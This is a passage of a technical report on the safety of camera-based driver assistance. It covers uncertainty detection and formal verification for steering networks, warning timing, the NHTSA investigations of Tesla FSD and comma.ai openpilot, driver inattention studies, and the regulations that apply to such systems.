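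Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, call softmax probabilities an unreliable measure of confidence for networks as complex as those that drive cars. openpilot's network estimates its own typical error, but it computes this estimate from the same features it uses to predict curvature, so an unfamiliar image can make both wrong.

### Comparing several predictions

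An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same recordings from different random starting weights. The networks should give similar angles on familiar images but may disagree on unfamiliar ones, where the training data did not determine what angle they should give.

Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar effect from one network. Dropout sets a random selection of the values inside the network to zero at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing so while the car drives, so repeated passes over one image give slightly different angles. For T predictions ŷₜ with mean ȳ, the variance is

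s² = (1/T) Σ (ŷₜ − ȳ)²

and its square root, the standard deviation, is in degrees. An invented example with five predictions shows what this can and cannot detect:

| Image | Predictions | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 1.9°, 2.0°, 2.0°, 2.0°, 2.1° | 2.0° | 0.06° |
| Fog | −6°, −1°, 1°, 3°, 8° | 1.0° | 4.6° |
| Bend hidden by mud | 0.0°, 0.0°, 0.1°, 0.1°, 0.2° | 0.1° | 0.07° |

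A threshold of 1° would flag the fog but miss the mud, because all five predictions for the mud are wrong in the same way. Networks with the same design and training data often make the same mistakes.

The networks in an ensemble also predict the same wrong steering angle for the broken-down van in the middle of the road. Training with squared error makes each network predict the average of steering left and steering right, which is straight at the van.

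#### Stopping the car when predictions disagree

In *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2019), Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues avoided averaging different steering angles by turning regression into classification. Their modified PilotNet divides the steering range into bins and gives each bin a probability, so "left" and "right" can both have high probabilities. They sampled the weights of its last layers with dropout, with variational inference (which learns a bell curve for each weight), and with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower method that makes fewer assumptions.

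The car took the most likely bin and then checked what share of the sampled networks gave an angle close to it. If the share fell below 70%, the car slowed down and alerted the operator. Below 60%, it braked and asked the operator to take over. It also slowed down if the mutual information exceeded 0.45. This quantity separates an ambiguous road from disagreement among the networks:

I = H(p̄) − (1/T) Σ H(pₜ), with H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

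Here pₜ holds the bin probabilities from pass t, p̄ is their average over the passes, and H measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. If two passes both give 50% to left and 50% to right, I is 0 because their predictions are the same. If one pass gives 100% to left and the other gives 100% to right, the average is still 50/50, but I is 0.69.

In the CARLA simulator, the team placed the car 40 metres from a stationary vehicle. In unfamiliar conditions, the version with variational inference completed the test safely in 90% of runs (± 5 percentage points) with the stopping rule and in none without it. In training conditions, it was always safe and issued no requests for help.

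That is a large improvement in one simple scenario. The team chose the thresholds after seeing how uncertainty rose as the car approached the obstacle, so a different obstacle might need different thresholds. They don't report how often the car would stop in unfamiliar but harmless conditions, such as rain on an empty road, or how many seconds of warning an operator would get.

A second test, on a roundabout, shows that sampling the weights does not alone make driving safer. Without a stopping rule, only the dropout version had a perfect score in the training weather, but its overall safety was 0.87 across the other conditions without rain and 0.58 with rain included.

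Sampling also costs computation. By the formula Michelmore and colleagues use, estimating a probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes

n > ln(2 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 738 samples

Because the convolutional layers stay fixed, only the small final layers have to run repeatedly for each image. An ensemble of five whole networks needs about five times the computation of one, since each network has to run in full.

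### Measuring how unfamiliar the image is

An autoencoder judges the image and ignores the steering. It is a network that compresses an image into a short code and then tries to rebuild the image from the code. If it has trained only on normal driving, it should rebuild normal roads well and unfamiliar scenes badly. The reconstruction error is the average squared difference between the original pixels x and the rebuilt pixels x′:

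e = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

SelfOracle, the detector that Stocco and Calzana describe, uses this error in four steps:

1. Train the autoencoder on images from normal drives and record its errors.
2. Fit a gamma distribution to the errors. This is a hump-shaped curve for positive numbers, with a longer tail on the right.
3. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate ε and set the threshold so that a share ε of the curve lies above it.
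4. While the car drives, average the errors over the last few frames and raise an alarm if the average exceeds the threshold.

In the paper's worked example, the fitted curve has a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, so the mean error is 15 / 392 = 0.038. A threshold of about 0.056 gives 5% false alarms, and one of about 0.065 gives 1%. The method is attractive mainly because it needs no examples of failure, and nobody can list every odd scene in advance.

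#### What SelfOracle caught

The team tested it in the Udacity simulator on three steering networks: DAVE-2 (PilotNet), Epoch and Chauffeur. Each network drove two laps of each of three tracks in normal conditions and in seven altered ones, which combined rain, snow, fog and a day-night cycle, for a total of 72 simulations. An alarm counted as correct only if it came in a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road.

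The table gives the results for a variational autoencoder, one of the two best designs.

| | Threshold for 5% false alarms | Threshold for 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Failures predicted | 77% | 56% |
| False alarms in normal conditions | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| False alarms in altered conditions | 11.9% | 5.2% |
| Alarms in altered conditions that preceded a failure | 28% | 32% |

The paper's introduction pairs the 77% with a false-alarm rate of 1%, but its detailed results give 4.6%. An hour has 1,200 three-second windows, so a 4.6% rate would mean about 55 false alarms an hour in good weather. The stricter threshold, with a rate of 0.2%, would reduce that to about two, but at that threshold the system misses almost half the failures.

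The false alarms in altered conditions are less clearly mistakes. Visibility may have been poor even though the car stayed on the road, and a driver might welcome some of those warnings.

The share of failures predicted depended heavily on the choice of autoencoder. A convolutional one predicted under 4% at the looser threshold, possibly because it reconstructed unfamiliar images almost as well as familiar ones. DeepRoad, an earlier method that compares each image with a sample of training images, predicted 33% of failures with about as many false alarms as the best autoencoders.

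The detector predicted failures almost as well about six seconds ahead as it did closer to the failure. Stocco and Calzana caution that this may be an artifact of the test, because the weather worsened gradually and the images were already unusual long before the car left the road. A sudden change, such as the sun appearing from behind a bridge, would not give as much warning. The team also ran the detector on recordings after the drives, so they did not test whether an alarm could prevent a failure.

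Reconstruction error is also an imperfect measure of danger. A strange building beside a straight road can raise the error without affecting the steering. A fork in bright sunshine may look entirely normal and still cause the network to steer wrongly. Thick fog could even be easy to reconstruct, because a nearly uniform grey image has little detail to get wrong.

### Checking the camera's view directly

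Software can detect common image problems with simple measurements. It can detect glare by counting saturated pixels, blur by measuring the sharpness of edges, and mud by looking for patches that hardly change while the car is moving. Such a check also identifies the cause, so the car can run the wipers or change the exposure before it alerts the driver. A driver monitoring system uses a similar check to detect when something covers the driver's face.

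Fog density can be estimated from contrast. In the earlier example, a lane marking was 44 grey levels brighter than the tarmac at 10 metres and 24 levels brighter at 30 metres. If the paint is equally bright at both distances,

β = ln(44 / 24) / (30 − 10) ≈ 0.03 per metre

which corresponds to a visibility of about 100 metres. Worn paint would throw this off, and so would a road without markings.

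The location of a blocked patch matters more than its size. Suppose a camera with 1,920 × 1,080 pixels covers 60° from left to right. A car 60 metres ahead, 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high, takes up about 55 × 46 pixels, or 0.12% of the image. A patch of glare that small could hide the car completely, while a much larger patch in the sky would be harmless. A detector that uses only the share of saturated pixels in the whole image could not flag the small patch without also flagging the large one.

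Direct checks also miss problems that nobody programmed them to find, but they complement an ensemble or an autoencoder. Although the five networks agreed despite the muddy lens, a direct check would easily detect the mud as a patch of the image that never changes.

### Proving how far the steering can shift

These detectors run while the car is driving, whereas formal verification is done beforehand and can show which conditions a network tolerates. A proof gives limits that the output cannot exceed for any image in a defined set, including images never run through the network, while a test gives the output for only one image.

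Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, applied this to steering in CARLA. At each of many places on a road, they recorded one image in clear conditions and another from exactly the same position in fog, at night or in low sun. They then defined every blend of the two:

x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_condition − x_clear), for s from 0 to 1

At s = 0 the image is clear, and at s = 1 it shows the full condition.

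#### Bound propagation on a toy network

Suppose a network's output depends on the strength s as follows:

y = max(0, s) − 2 · max(0, s − 0.5)

The output is 0 for the clear image (s = 0) and the full condition (s = 1), but it reaches 0.5 at s = 0.5. Testing only the two endpoints would miss this peak.

Bound propagation works with ranges instead of single values. For s between 0 and 1, the first maximum lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5. The output must therefore lie between 0 − 2 × 0.5 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. This range is safe to rely on but too wide, because the first maximum cannot be 1 while the second is 0. Dividing s into smaller pieces and taking the worst result narrows it:

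| Pieces | Guaranteed range of the output |
|---|---|
| 1 | −1 to 1 |
| 4 | −0.25 to 0.75 |
| 16 | −0.06 to 0.56 |
| True range | 0 to 0.5 |

If the safe limit were 0.6, only the calculation with 16 pieces would prove the network safe. Ghalan and colleagues also used 16 pieces at each position, but their method, CROWN, encloses each non-linear step between two straight lines, which gives tighter limits than this simple arithmetic.

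#### Four small networks on two roads

The team verified four CNNs, two for a simulated highway and two for a city arterial road with tighter corners. For each road, one network was trained only in clear conditions and the other in all four conditions. The four networks contain between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. The largest has nearly as many as PilotNet, which has about 107,000, but it is far smaller than the networks in current driving systems.

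The car drove at a constant 20 mph (32 km/h) and had 67 cm to spare on each side. The team calculated how large a constant steering error would use up that space in T seconds:

δ = 2 · L · 0.67 m / (v² · T²)

With a wheelbase L of 3.0 metres, a speed v of 8.9 m/s and T = 1.85 seconds, this gives a limit of about 0.84° at the front wheels. A network received a certificate if the condition could not shift its steering by more than this limit on average along the road, even if the strength s varied arbitrarily from place to place. The certificate is a mathematical result and has no regulatory standing.

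| Network | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, trained in clear conditions | Stayed in lane, certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Highway, trained in all four | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified |
| Arterial, trained in clear conditions | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
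| Arterial, trained in all four | Stayed in lane, not certified | Stayed in lane, not certified | Stayed in lane, certified |

The proof and the simulated drives agree in 10 of the 12 cases. Agreement in the six highway cases is weaker evidence, because the team chose T from the steering errors at which highway laps began to fail. They then used the same value on the arterial, where four of six cases agree. In the other two, the proof is more cautious than the drives, because no constant strength of fog or darkness breaks the limit but a pattern that varies along the road does. The proof covers every such pattern over 133 positions in a few minutes, whereas simulating every combination of just ten strengths at each position would take 10¹³³ runs.

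The arterial results also include possible failures between the test cases. For the network trained in clear conditions, full fog shifted the average steering by 0.69 times the limit, but the blend at s = 0.41 shifted it by 1.01 times the limit. Low sun shifted it by 0.37 times the limit at full strength and 1.87 times at s = 0.60. The network would have passed in both conditions if it had been checked only at full strength.

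Ghalan and colleagues argue that the intermediate strengths explain why this network left its lane. That doesn't follow, because the failed laps used the full conditions, where the average shift was within the limit. They have not yet driven the car at the intermediate strengths, and they call the evidence preliminary.

#### What the certificate leaves open

An average over the whole road can hide a short, dangerous error. Suppose fog shifts the steering by five times the limit at two neighbouring positions on the arterial, about three seconds of driving, and nowhere else. The average over 133 positions is 2 × 5 / 133 = 0.08 times the limit, so the network passes certification even though the car would probably leave the lane. The team also tried judging networks by the single worst image, but this rejected networks that drove well. In low sun, the certified arterial network used up all 67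 cm in one lap.

The blends also differ from real weather. In fog with 100 metres' visibility, a marking 60 metres away keeps 17% of its contrast. Mixing that image half and half with a clear one gives 58%, while fog half as dense would give 41%. Blending daylight with low sun superimposes two sets of shadows. The proof holds for every blended image, but nobody has shown that those images include the ones a camera would record in light fog. Such differences can have a large effect. In an earlier attempt, a physical fog formula produced images that looked fairly similar to CARLA's fog, but the network reacted to them far more strongly than to the simulator's own fog.

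The proof does not cover rain, other disturbances, or junctions, where a separate controller steered. It also covers only the recorded positions, not the unfamiliar images that follow once the car has drifted. The permitted steering error shrinks with the square of the speed, so with the same lane and T it would be only 0.09° at 100 km/h.

### How early a warning has to come

Even a perfect detector is useless if the driver has no time to act on it. To stop from speed v, a driver with reaction time t and braking deceleration a needs a distance of

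D = v · t + v² / (2a)

At 100 km/h, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes firmly at 7 m/s² on a dry road needs 97 metres to stop for a stationary car. At that speed, the car covers 97 metres in 3.5 seconds. Ghalan and colleagues cite 1.5 seconds as a typical reaction time to a surprise. A driver who has to look up from a screen and work out what is wrong may need longer, so the last column of the table uses three seconds.

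| Warning before impact | Impact speed, 1.5 s reaction | Impact speed, 3 s reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Stops in time | Just stops |
| 4 s | Stops in time | 70 km/h |
| 3 s | 49 km/h | 100 km/h |
| 2 s | 86 km/h | 100 km/h |
| 1 s | 100 km/h | 100 km/h |

A correct warning is useless if it comes only one second before impact. Steering errors can leave even less time. If the worst error in Seferian and Yang's rain experiment persisted, a car at 90 km/h would cross the line in 0.8 seconds, too soon for even an instant alert to help.

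Averaging over several frames delays detection and so reduces the time available to respond. A higher threshold adds further delay when visibility worsens gradually. An early detector can still leave plenty of time if fog closes in over a minute, but if the car comes over a hill into low sun, the problem and the danger may arrive together. Safety then depends on measures such as slowing down at once and having already kept a longer distance from the car ahead.

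### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Late warnings are central to a US investigation of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's partial automation system. When Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and relying on cameras alone, it also introduced a degradation detection system, which recognises when a camera's view is too poor to trust.

The regulator NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD (PE24031) in October 2024 after four crashes in reduced visibility. In one, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, a 2021 Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian. On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002), which covers about 3.2 million cars. Just Auto describes this as a required step before the agency can pursue a recall. As of that month, NHTSA had not found a defect in the cars.

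NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the new stage of the investigation, reports nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's records showed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA also planned to analyse six more recent incidents.

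Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to the regulator. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. Tesla did not claim that the update would have prevented those three, or that it could have affected the other six. In March NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

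Tesla has also said publicly that it solved the problem of glare. The NHTSA document that closed the preliminary stage refers to an April 2025 earnings call in which Tesla described a "direct photon-counting" capability. If this means that the network works from raw sensor values, it could preserve detail that ordinary image processing discards, but it could not restore detail where the sensor itself is saturated.

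The nine crashes don't give a failure rate. Tesla told investigators that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes some went unreported. FSD is also a closed commercial system, so the crashes can't be compared with the failures of PilotNet or any other published CNN. Outsiders can learn little from the public record. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were redacted or were requests for redaction.

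On 2 July 2026 the regulator sent Tesla a list of questions, which Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes as a 24-part demand. The letter, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), excludes conditions that a car can clear by itself, such as ordinary rain with wipers or darkness with headlights. For the rest, it asks for each part of the time available to the driver:

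- from the moment something first obscures the view until the system recognises it
- from first detection to the alert
- from the alert to the system switching off
- from the last visibility alert to the crash, for each crash

NHTSA also asks for the monthly distance driven in each mode, which would help investigators calculate a crash rate, and for material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The title alone proves little, and Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* notes that the document's contents are not public. The article also reports that NHTSA wants to know why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the sound. A driver who is looking away could easily miss a silent alert, however early it appears.

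Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on the radar document and on the timing of alerts in each crash.

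## Deploying automated steering with a monitored driver

A manufacturer can test automated steering and driver monitoring separately, but multiplying their failure rates may greatly understate how often the two systems fail together, because low sun can impair the road-facing and driver-facing cameras at the same time.

### When both safeguards fail together

Suppose glare is present 2% of the time and makes both systems worse. All the figures in this example are invented.

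| | Glare | No glare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time | 2% | 98% | – |
| Steering failures per hour | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.0000298 |
| Chance that the car misses an inattentive driver | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.059 |

Multiplying the two averages gives 0.0000298 × 0.059, or about 1.8 joint failures per million hours with an inattentive driver. The correct calculation multiplies within each condition first and then adds:

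0.02 × 0.001 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.00001 × 0.05 ≈ 10.5 per million hours

This is about six times the first estimate. Some 95% of the joint failures occur in glare, which is present for only one hour in 50. In general, if p is the steering failure rate and q the chance of missing an inattentive driver,

average(p · q) = average(p) × average(q) + covariance(p, q)

The covariance is positive when p and q tend to be high at the same time. Separate tests of the two systems, each averaged over all conditions, give no information about the covariance.

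If drivers are inattentive 10% of the time, the joint rate falls to 1.05 per million hours of all driving. A million cars that each use automated steering for 300 hours a year would then have about 315 joint failures a year, whereas assuming independence gives 53. Drivers might pay more attention in glare. If they were inattentive only 2% of the time there, the rate would drop to 0.25 per million hours.

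The example also changes which improvements look worthwhile:

| Change | Joint failures per million hours with an inattentive driver |
|---|---|
| None | 10.5 |
| Steering fails half as often without glare | 10.2 |
| Monitoring misses half as many drivers without glare | 10.2 |
| Car withdraws automated steering in 80% of glare | 2.5 |
| Monitoring works as well in glare as without it | 1.5 |

The fourth row assumes that the driver takes over and steers safely, which is optimistic if the sun is in their eyes too.

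To measure the real correlation, researchers would have to record from both cameras in the same car and the same light. They cannot get it by combining results from the experiments on gaze and steering networks, because those experiments used different cars, places and weather.

### Noticing, understanding and acting

A driver who is looking at a screen when the steering fails must look up, work out what is wrong, choose a response, and then steer or brake. In the earlier example of a 1° steering bias at 90 km/h, the car crossed the line after about 2.5 seconds. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to respond after looking up would have to look up within about a second of the error's start to correct it in time.

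For a look away of G seconds, longer than one second, the share of failures during that look that the driver cannot correct is therefore

(G − 1) / G

This is 50% for a two-second look and 80% for a five-second look. A distraction warning after three seconds or more comes too late for a fault like this one that begins when the driver looks away. Such warnings help mainly by discouraging drivers from looking away for so long. They can still help a driver avoid a slower danger, such as a stopped car several hundred metres ahead.

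Reaction times also vary widely. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton reported in 2017 that drivers in a simulator took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when the car asked them to. The situations were not urgent, so the longest times are weak evidence of how long drivers would take in an emergency. But a designer who plans for the average driver will leave some drivers without enough time.

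A driver who is watching the road may still fail to respond to a hazard. Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo Cars had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track, then put a stationary car or a large bag in its path. Twenty-one people (28%) hit the object even though they were looking at it. They had received instructions about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road, but they apparently expected the car to avoid the object.

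That 28% comes from a staged event after a long stretch of faultless driving, so it isn't a failure rate for public roads. But some drivers were watching and still did not act, a failure that even a perfect gaze camera would miss. A model of joint failure therefore needs an additional term for such drivers, who may be most common in the cars whose automation works best.

### How attention changes with use

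The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) followed 20 drivers for a month, ten of whom drove a Volvo with partial automation. After a month, these ten were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking their hands off the wheel, as when they first had the car. The sample is small, but comparing each driver with their own earlier behavior removes some of the effect of differences between individuals.

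A later IIHS study followed 14 people as they drove a Tesla. They covered a little over 12,000 miles (19,000 km) with Autopilot on and received 3,858 attention warnings, roughly one every 3 miles. They typically responded in about three seconds, and warnings escalated less often as the weeks passed. The drivers may have been paying more attention, or they may only have learned how to satisfy the system. Some evidence favours the second explanation, since they also did more things unrelated to driving around the time of the warnings.

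Many users also misunderstand their role. In a 2022 IIHS survey of about 600 regular users, 53% of those with GM's Super Cruise, 42% with Tesla's Autopilot and 12% with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist said they were comfortable treating their car as self-driving. People who trust automation may choose the more capable systems, so the survey can't show that the systems caused the trust.

However, Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT concluded in 2019 that drivers stayed reasonably vigilant while using Tesla's Autopilot, after examining nearly 19,000 times that drivers disengaged it. Early versions of Autopilot needed frequent correction, which gave drivers a reason to keep watching, so the result may not apply to a system that makes a serious mistake once a year.

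Better steering can therefore improve safety less than expected. Suppose one system fails every 100 hours and its drivers are inattentive 5% of the time, so a failure coincides with inattention every 2,000 hours. An improved system fails every 1,000 hours, but its drivers are inattentive 20% of the time, so the interval grows to 5,000 hours. The steering is ten times as reliable, but the interval is only 2.5 times as long. If inattention rose above 50%, the improved system would be more dangerous than the original.

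### Crash rates

In 2024 IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, compared crashes and insurance claims for Nissan and BMW cars with different equipment. They found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Some Nissans with partial automation crashed less, but the difference also appeared on slower roads, where drivers seldom use the system, so something else about those cars or their owners probably explains it. Automatic emergency braking, by contrast, cuts police-reported rear-end crashes by about half in IIHS studies.

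Tesla has long published figures that appear to favour Autopilot. Transport researcher Noah Goodall reanalysed them and found that the crash rate with Autopilot was 43% lower than in Teslas driven with simpler assistance. The difference fell to 10% after he adjusted for the larger share of Autopilot driving that takes place on motorways. He also estimated that adjusting for the age of Tesla drivers would raise the reported crash rates by 11%.

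Automated steering could prevent some lane departures by tired drivers while causing other crashes among drivers who trust it too much. An average effect on crashes near zero may therefore hide two opposite effects. Crash totals can't separate them without data on whether the system was steering and what the driver was doing.

### The openpilot investigation

On 21 September 2026 the US regulator NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE26007, of comma.ai's devices and the openpilot software that runs on them. It covers about 30,000 devices of three generations: the comma three, 3X and four. Each device plugs into the owner's existing car and sends steering, accelerator and brake commands over the car's internal network.

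NHTSA knows of five crashes in which cars with these devices hit stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane. Two of the crashes killed three people, and 11 others were injured. Lambert reports that NHTSA learned of the crashes from manufacturers' crash reports, a consumer complaint and enquiries to police. He found only four of the five listed reports in the public data.

#### What NHTSA has and has not established

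Press accounts differ on how many of the five crashes happened with the system "powered on or engaged". Carscoops' *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths* (2026) says all five, while Lambert and Castillo (2026), in *NHTSA Investigates Comma AI Openpilot After Fatal Crashes*, say only multiple crashes. Lambert quotes that phrase from NHTSA, so the narrower claim is safer. "Powered on" is also weaker than "engaged", because a device can be on while the human steers and brakes.

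| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| Five cars with comma devices hit slow or stopped vehicles, and three people died | In the record NHTSA used to open the case |
| The system was on or engaged | Confirmed by NHTSA for multiple crashes |
| openpilot failed to detect or respond to the vehicles | A possibility raised by NHTSA's early review of the data |
| Some cars ran modified software | Suspected by NHTSA in some crashes; reported by comma.ai in one |
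| The devices have a safety defect | No finding |

The best-documented crash happened in Ascension Parish, Louisiana, in February 2026. Infobae's *Dispositivo de manejo asistido de Comma.ai, bajo investigación* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch, reports that a 2022 Toyota RAV4 hit an unoccupied police car stopped in the left lane with its emergency lights on. Two passengers in the back of the Toyota died. One person died in the other fatal crash.

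The Toyota was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot modified by outside developers. Lambert found that comma.ai's crash report says the device "appears to have been running 3rd party" software. The company did not answer requests for comment, according to Infobae.

The modification matters legally and technically, but it does not establish what caused the crash. FrogPilot might have changed how the car braked or monitored the driver, or it might have changed nothing relevant to the crash. To find out, investigators would have to compare the code and, ideally, run both versions on the recorded images. The public accounts don't mention such a test.

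It is also unclear which system in each car was supposed to brake. comma.ai's *Supported Cars* page lists 332 models and the system that provides adaptive cruise control in each, because openpilot does not control the speed in every car. Castillo relays Rivian owners' claims, which he had not verified, that openpilot depended on the car's own radar to keep its distance. If the carmaker's cruise control set the speed in one of the five crashes, a failure to brake in that crash would not be evidence about openpilot's network.

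#### A known limit and a hands-free promise

Whatever the cause, comma.ai knew about this type of danger. According to Infobae, the company warns on its website that stationary vehicles in the same lane can affect the performance of its cruise control, and that the system has limits in hard braking. Ford's cruise control had a similar weakness.

NHTSA also quotes comma.ai's advertising, including the promise of "hands free driving for the car you already have". The company's conditions require an alert driver who is ready to take over at all times. Strictly speaking, the two are compatible, since a driver can watch the road without holding the wheel. But Lambert says NHTSA also quotes the claim that the software "can drive for hours without intervention", and a buyer who reads this may conclude that there is little to watch for.

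In October 2016 comma.ai cancelled its first product after NHTSA asked for information about it. Founder George Hotz complained in a message quoted by Fortune (2016) that there had been no attempt at a dialogue. He then released the software openly, so anyone could inspect or change it.

Five crashes don't give a crash rate without the number of miles driven. If 30,000 devices each steered for 5,000 miles a year, they would cover 150 million miles. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so about two deaths a year would match the national average. This comparison is very rough, because the real mileage and the period of the crashes are uncertain, the list contains only one type of crash, and motorways are safer than the average road. But it shows that the number of deaths alone isn't enough to tell whether openpilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving.

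NHTSA can close a preliminary evaluation without action or upgrade it to an engineering analysis. It took 17 months to upgrade its evaluation of Tesla's low-visibility crashes. The ten newest investigations in a later NHTSA list, all opened between 23 October and 19 November 2026, include no engineering analysis of comma.ai.

### What the rules require

European law and United Nations rules require cars to be examined before sale, while the US government mostly investigates afterwards. Consumer ratings, such as those from IIHS and Euro NCAP, put pressure on manufacturers but do not legally bind them.

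| Scheme | Legal force | What it examines | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU distraction warning | Required in all new cars since July 2026 | Warnings for a long look at a low area, such as the driver's lap | Repeated short looks; the quality of automated steering |
| UN Regulation 171 | Part of vehicle approval in countries that apply it | Steering and speed assistance, driver monitoring, escalating warnings, the maker's safety processes | A limit on how often monitoring may fail in each kind of light |
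| IIHS safeguard rating | Voluntary | Monitoring, reminders, emergency response, limits on use | How well the car steers or detects obstacles |
| US federal rules | Crash reporting and defect law | Crashes and suspected defects after sale | A performance test of Level 2 steering or driver monitoring before sale |

#### Europe and the United Nations

Under the EU rule, the car must warn a driver who looks continuously at the low area for 3.5 seconds at speeds above 50 km/h, or for 6 seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. At 120 km/h, a car travels 117 metres in 3.5 seconds. The driver can switch the warning off, but it comes back on when the car next starts.

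This rule targets ordinary distraction in any new car, whether or not the car can steer itself. Like Ford's timer, it can miss repeated short looks. It can also miss looks at a phone held in front of the windscreen, because the phone is outside the low area.

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, deals with partial automation more directly. The car must detect a disengaged driver, issue increasingly urgent warnings, and stop if the driver does not respond. It must also block reactivation of the system after repeated or prolonged driver disengagement. The authorities examine the manufacturer's safety documents and test the car on a track and on public roads. The manufacturer must monitor the system after sale, report serious events, and avoid misleading names and advertising.

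The original version of the regulation required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Later amendments make hands-free use possible on motorways, which makes the cabin camera much more important. The regulation would be stronger if it set a maximum rate of missed distraction for each lighting condition. Without such a limit, a manufacturer can meet the time limits in evenly lit daylight with a camera that loses track of the driver's eyes in low sun.

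Approval rules are written for vehicle manufacturers and do not fit a device that an owner attaches to a finished car. The device maker did not build the car, and the carmaker never tested the two together.

#### IIHS ratings

IIHS published its first safeguard ratings in March 2024. Of 14 partial automation systems, it rated none good, one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. IIHS checks whether the car detects a driver who looks away or whose hands are busy, how soon it warns, what it does if the driver never responds, and whether it lets someone use the automation without a seat belt.

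The IIHS time limits are looser than Euro NCAP's. A car has up to 15 seconds to combine two types of alert, such as a sound and a visual message, and at 120 km/h it covers 500 metres in that time. A good IIHS rating therefore means that the car eventually deals with a persistently inattentive driver, but not that it would warn a driver in time to avoid a stopped vehicle.

The IIHS rating also leaves out the performance of the steering and the obstacle sensors, so in terms of the invented example, it describes q in good conditions but does not measure p.

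#### The United States

US manufacturers certify their own cars, and no federal standard sets minimum performance requirements for Level 2 steering or driver monitoring. The NTSB (2026) listed the lack of federal guidelines as a safety issue in its investigation of the Ford crashes. NHTSA can still order a recall if it finds a safety defect, but it first has to learn about the crashes.

NHTSA's main tool is a standing order that requires companies to report certain crashes. According to NHTSA, a company must report a Level 2 crash that meets the criteria within five calendar days of receiving notice of it, but individual consumers have no duty to report anything. Because companies can report only the crashes they hear about, the NTSB concluded that the completeness of the Level 2 data "cannot be assured."

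In *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Consumer Reports notes that many manufacturers still collect driving data for their own development. Ford had such a programme but did not design it to transmit crash data. Consumer Reports asks NHTSA to clarify the duties of companies that are technically able to obtain crash data.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, objects to the cost of reporting. It says NHTSA's estimate of 3,704 driver-assistance reports a year is too low and warns of a growing burden. The objection has some force, because crash rates can't be calculated from reports that omit mileage. Requiring each company to report the distance driven with the system on would make the existing reports far more useful, at little extra cost to companies that already record it.

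Uneven data can make crash counts misleading, as Tesla's reports show. Electrek counts nearly 4,000 Tesla crashes, roughly 85% of all Level 2 reports, but says Tesla probably also has the most miles driven with such systems. A company whose cars automatically transmit crash data can also look worse than one that rarely receives such data. Tesla redacts the crash description and software version in nearly all its reports, so outsiders can't tell whether an update made a difference.

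### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in particular conditions. Two international documents describe much of what it should contain. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, because the design is inadequate for a situation or because people misuse the system in foreseeable ways. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance on machine learning, including how to choose training data and monitor a network after release. Neither document sets a maximum crash rate.

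ISO 21448 fits the cases in this field well because it covers hazards that occur without a malfunction. Ford's distraction timer worked as designed, and a CNN that steers wrongly in fog does so without any part having failed. The standard divides situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers then try to make the known hazards acceptably rare and to discover the unknown ones.

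comma.ai warns about stopped cars in the lane, so they are a known hazard for openpilot. A safety case that relies on the driver to brake would need evidence that drivers using openpilot notice stopped cars often enough, including drivers who have used it for months without trouble.

#### Operating conditions that the car can recognise

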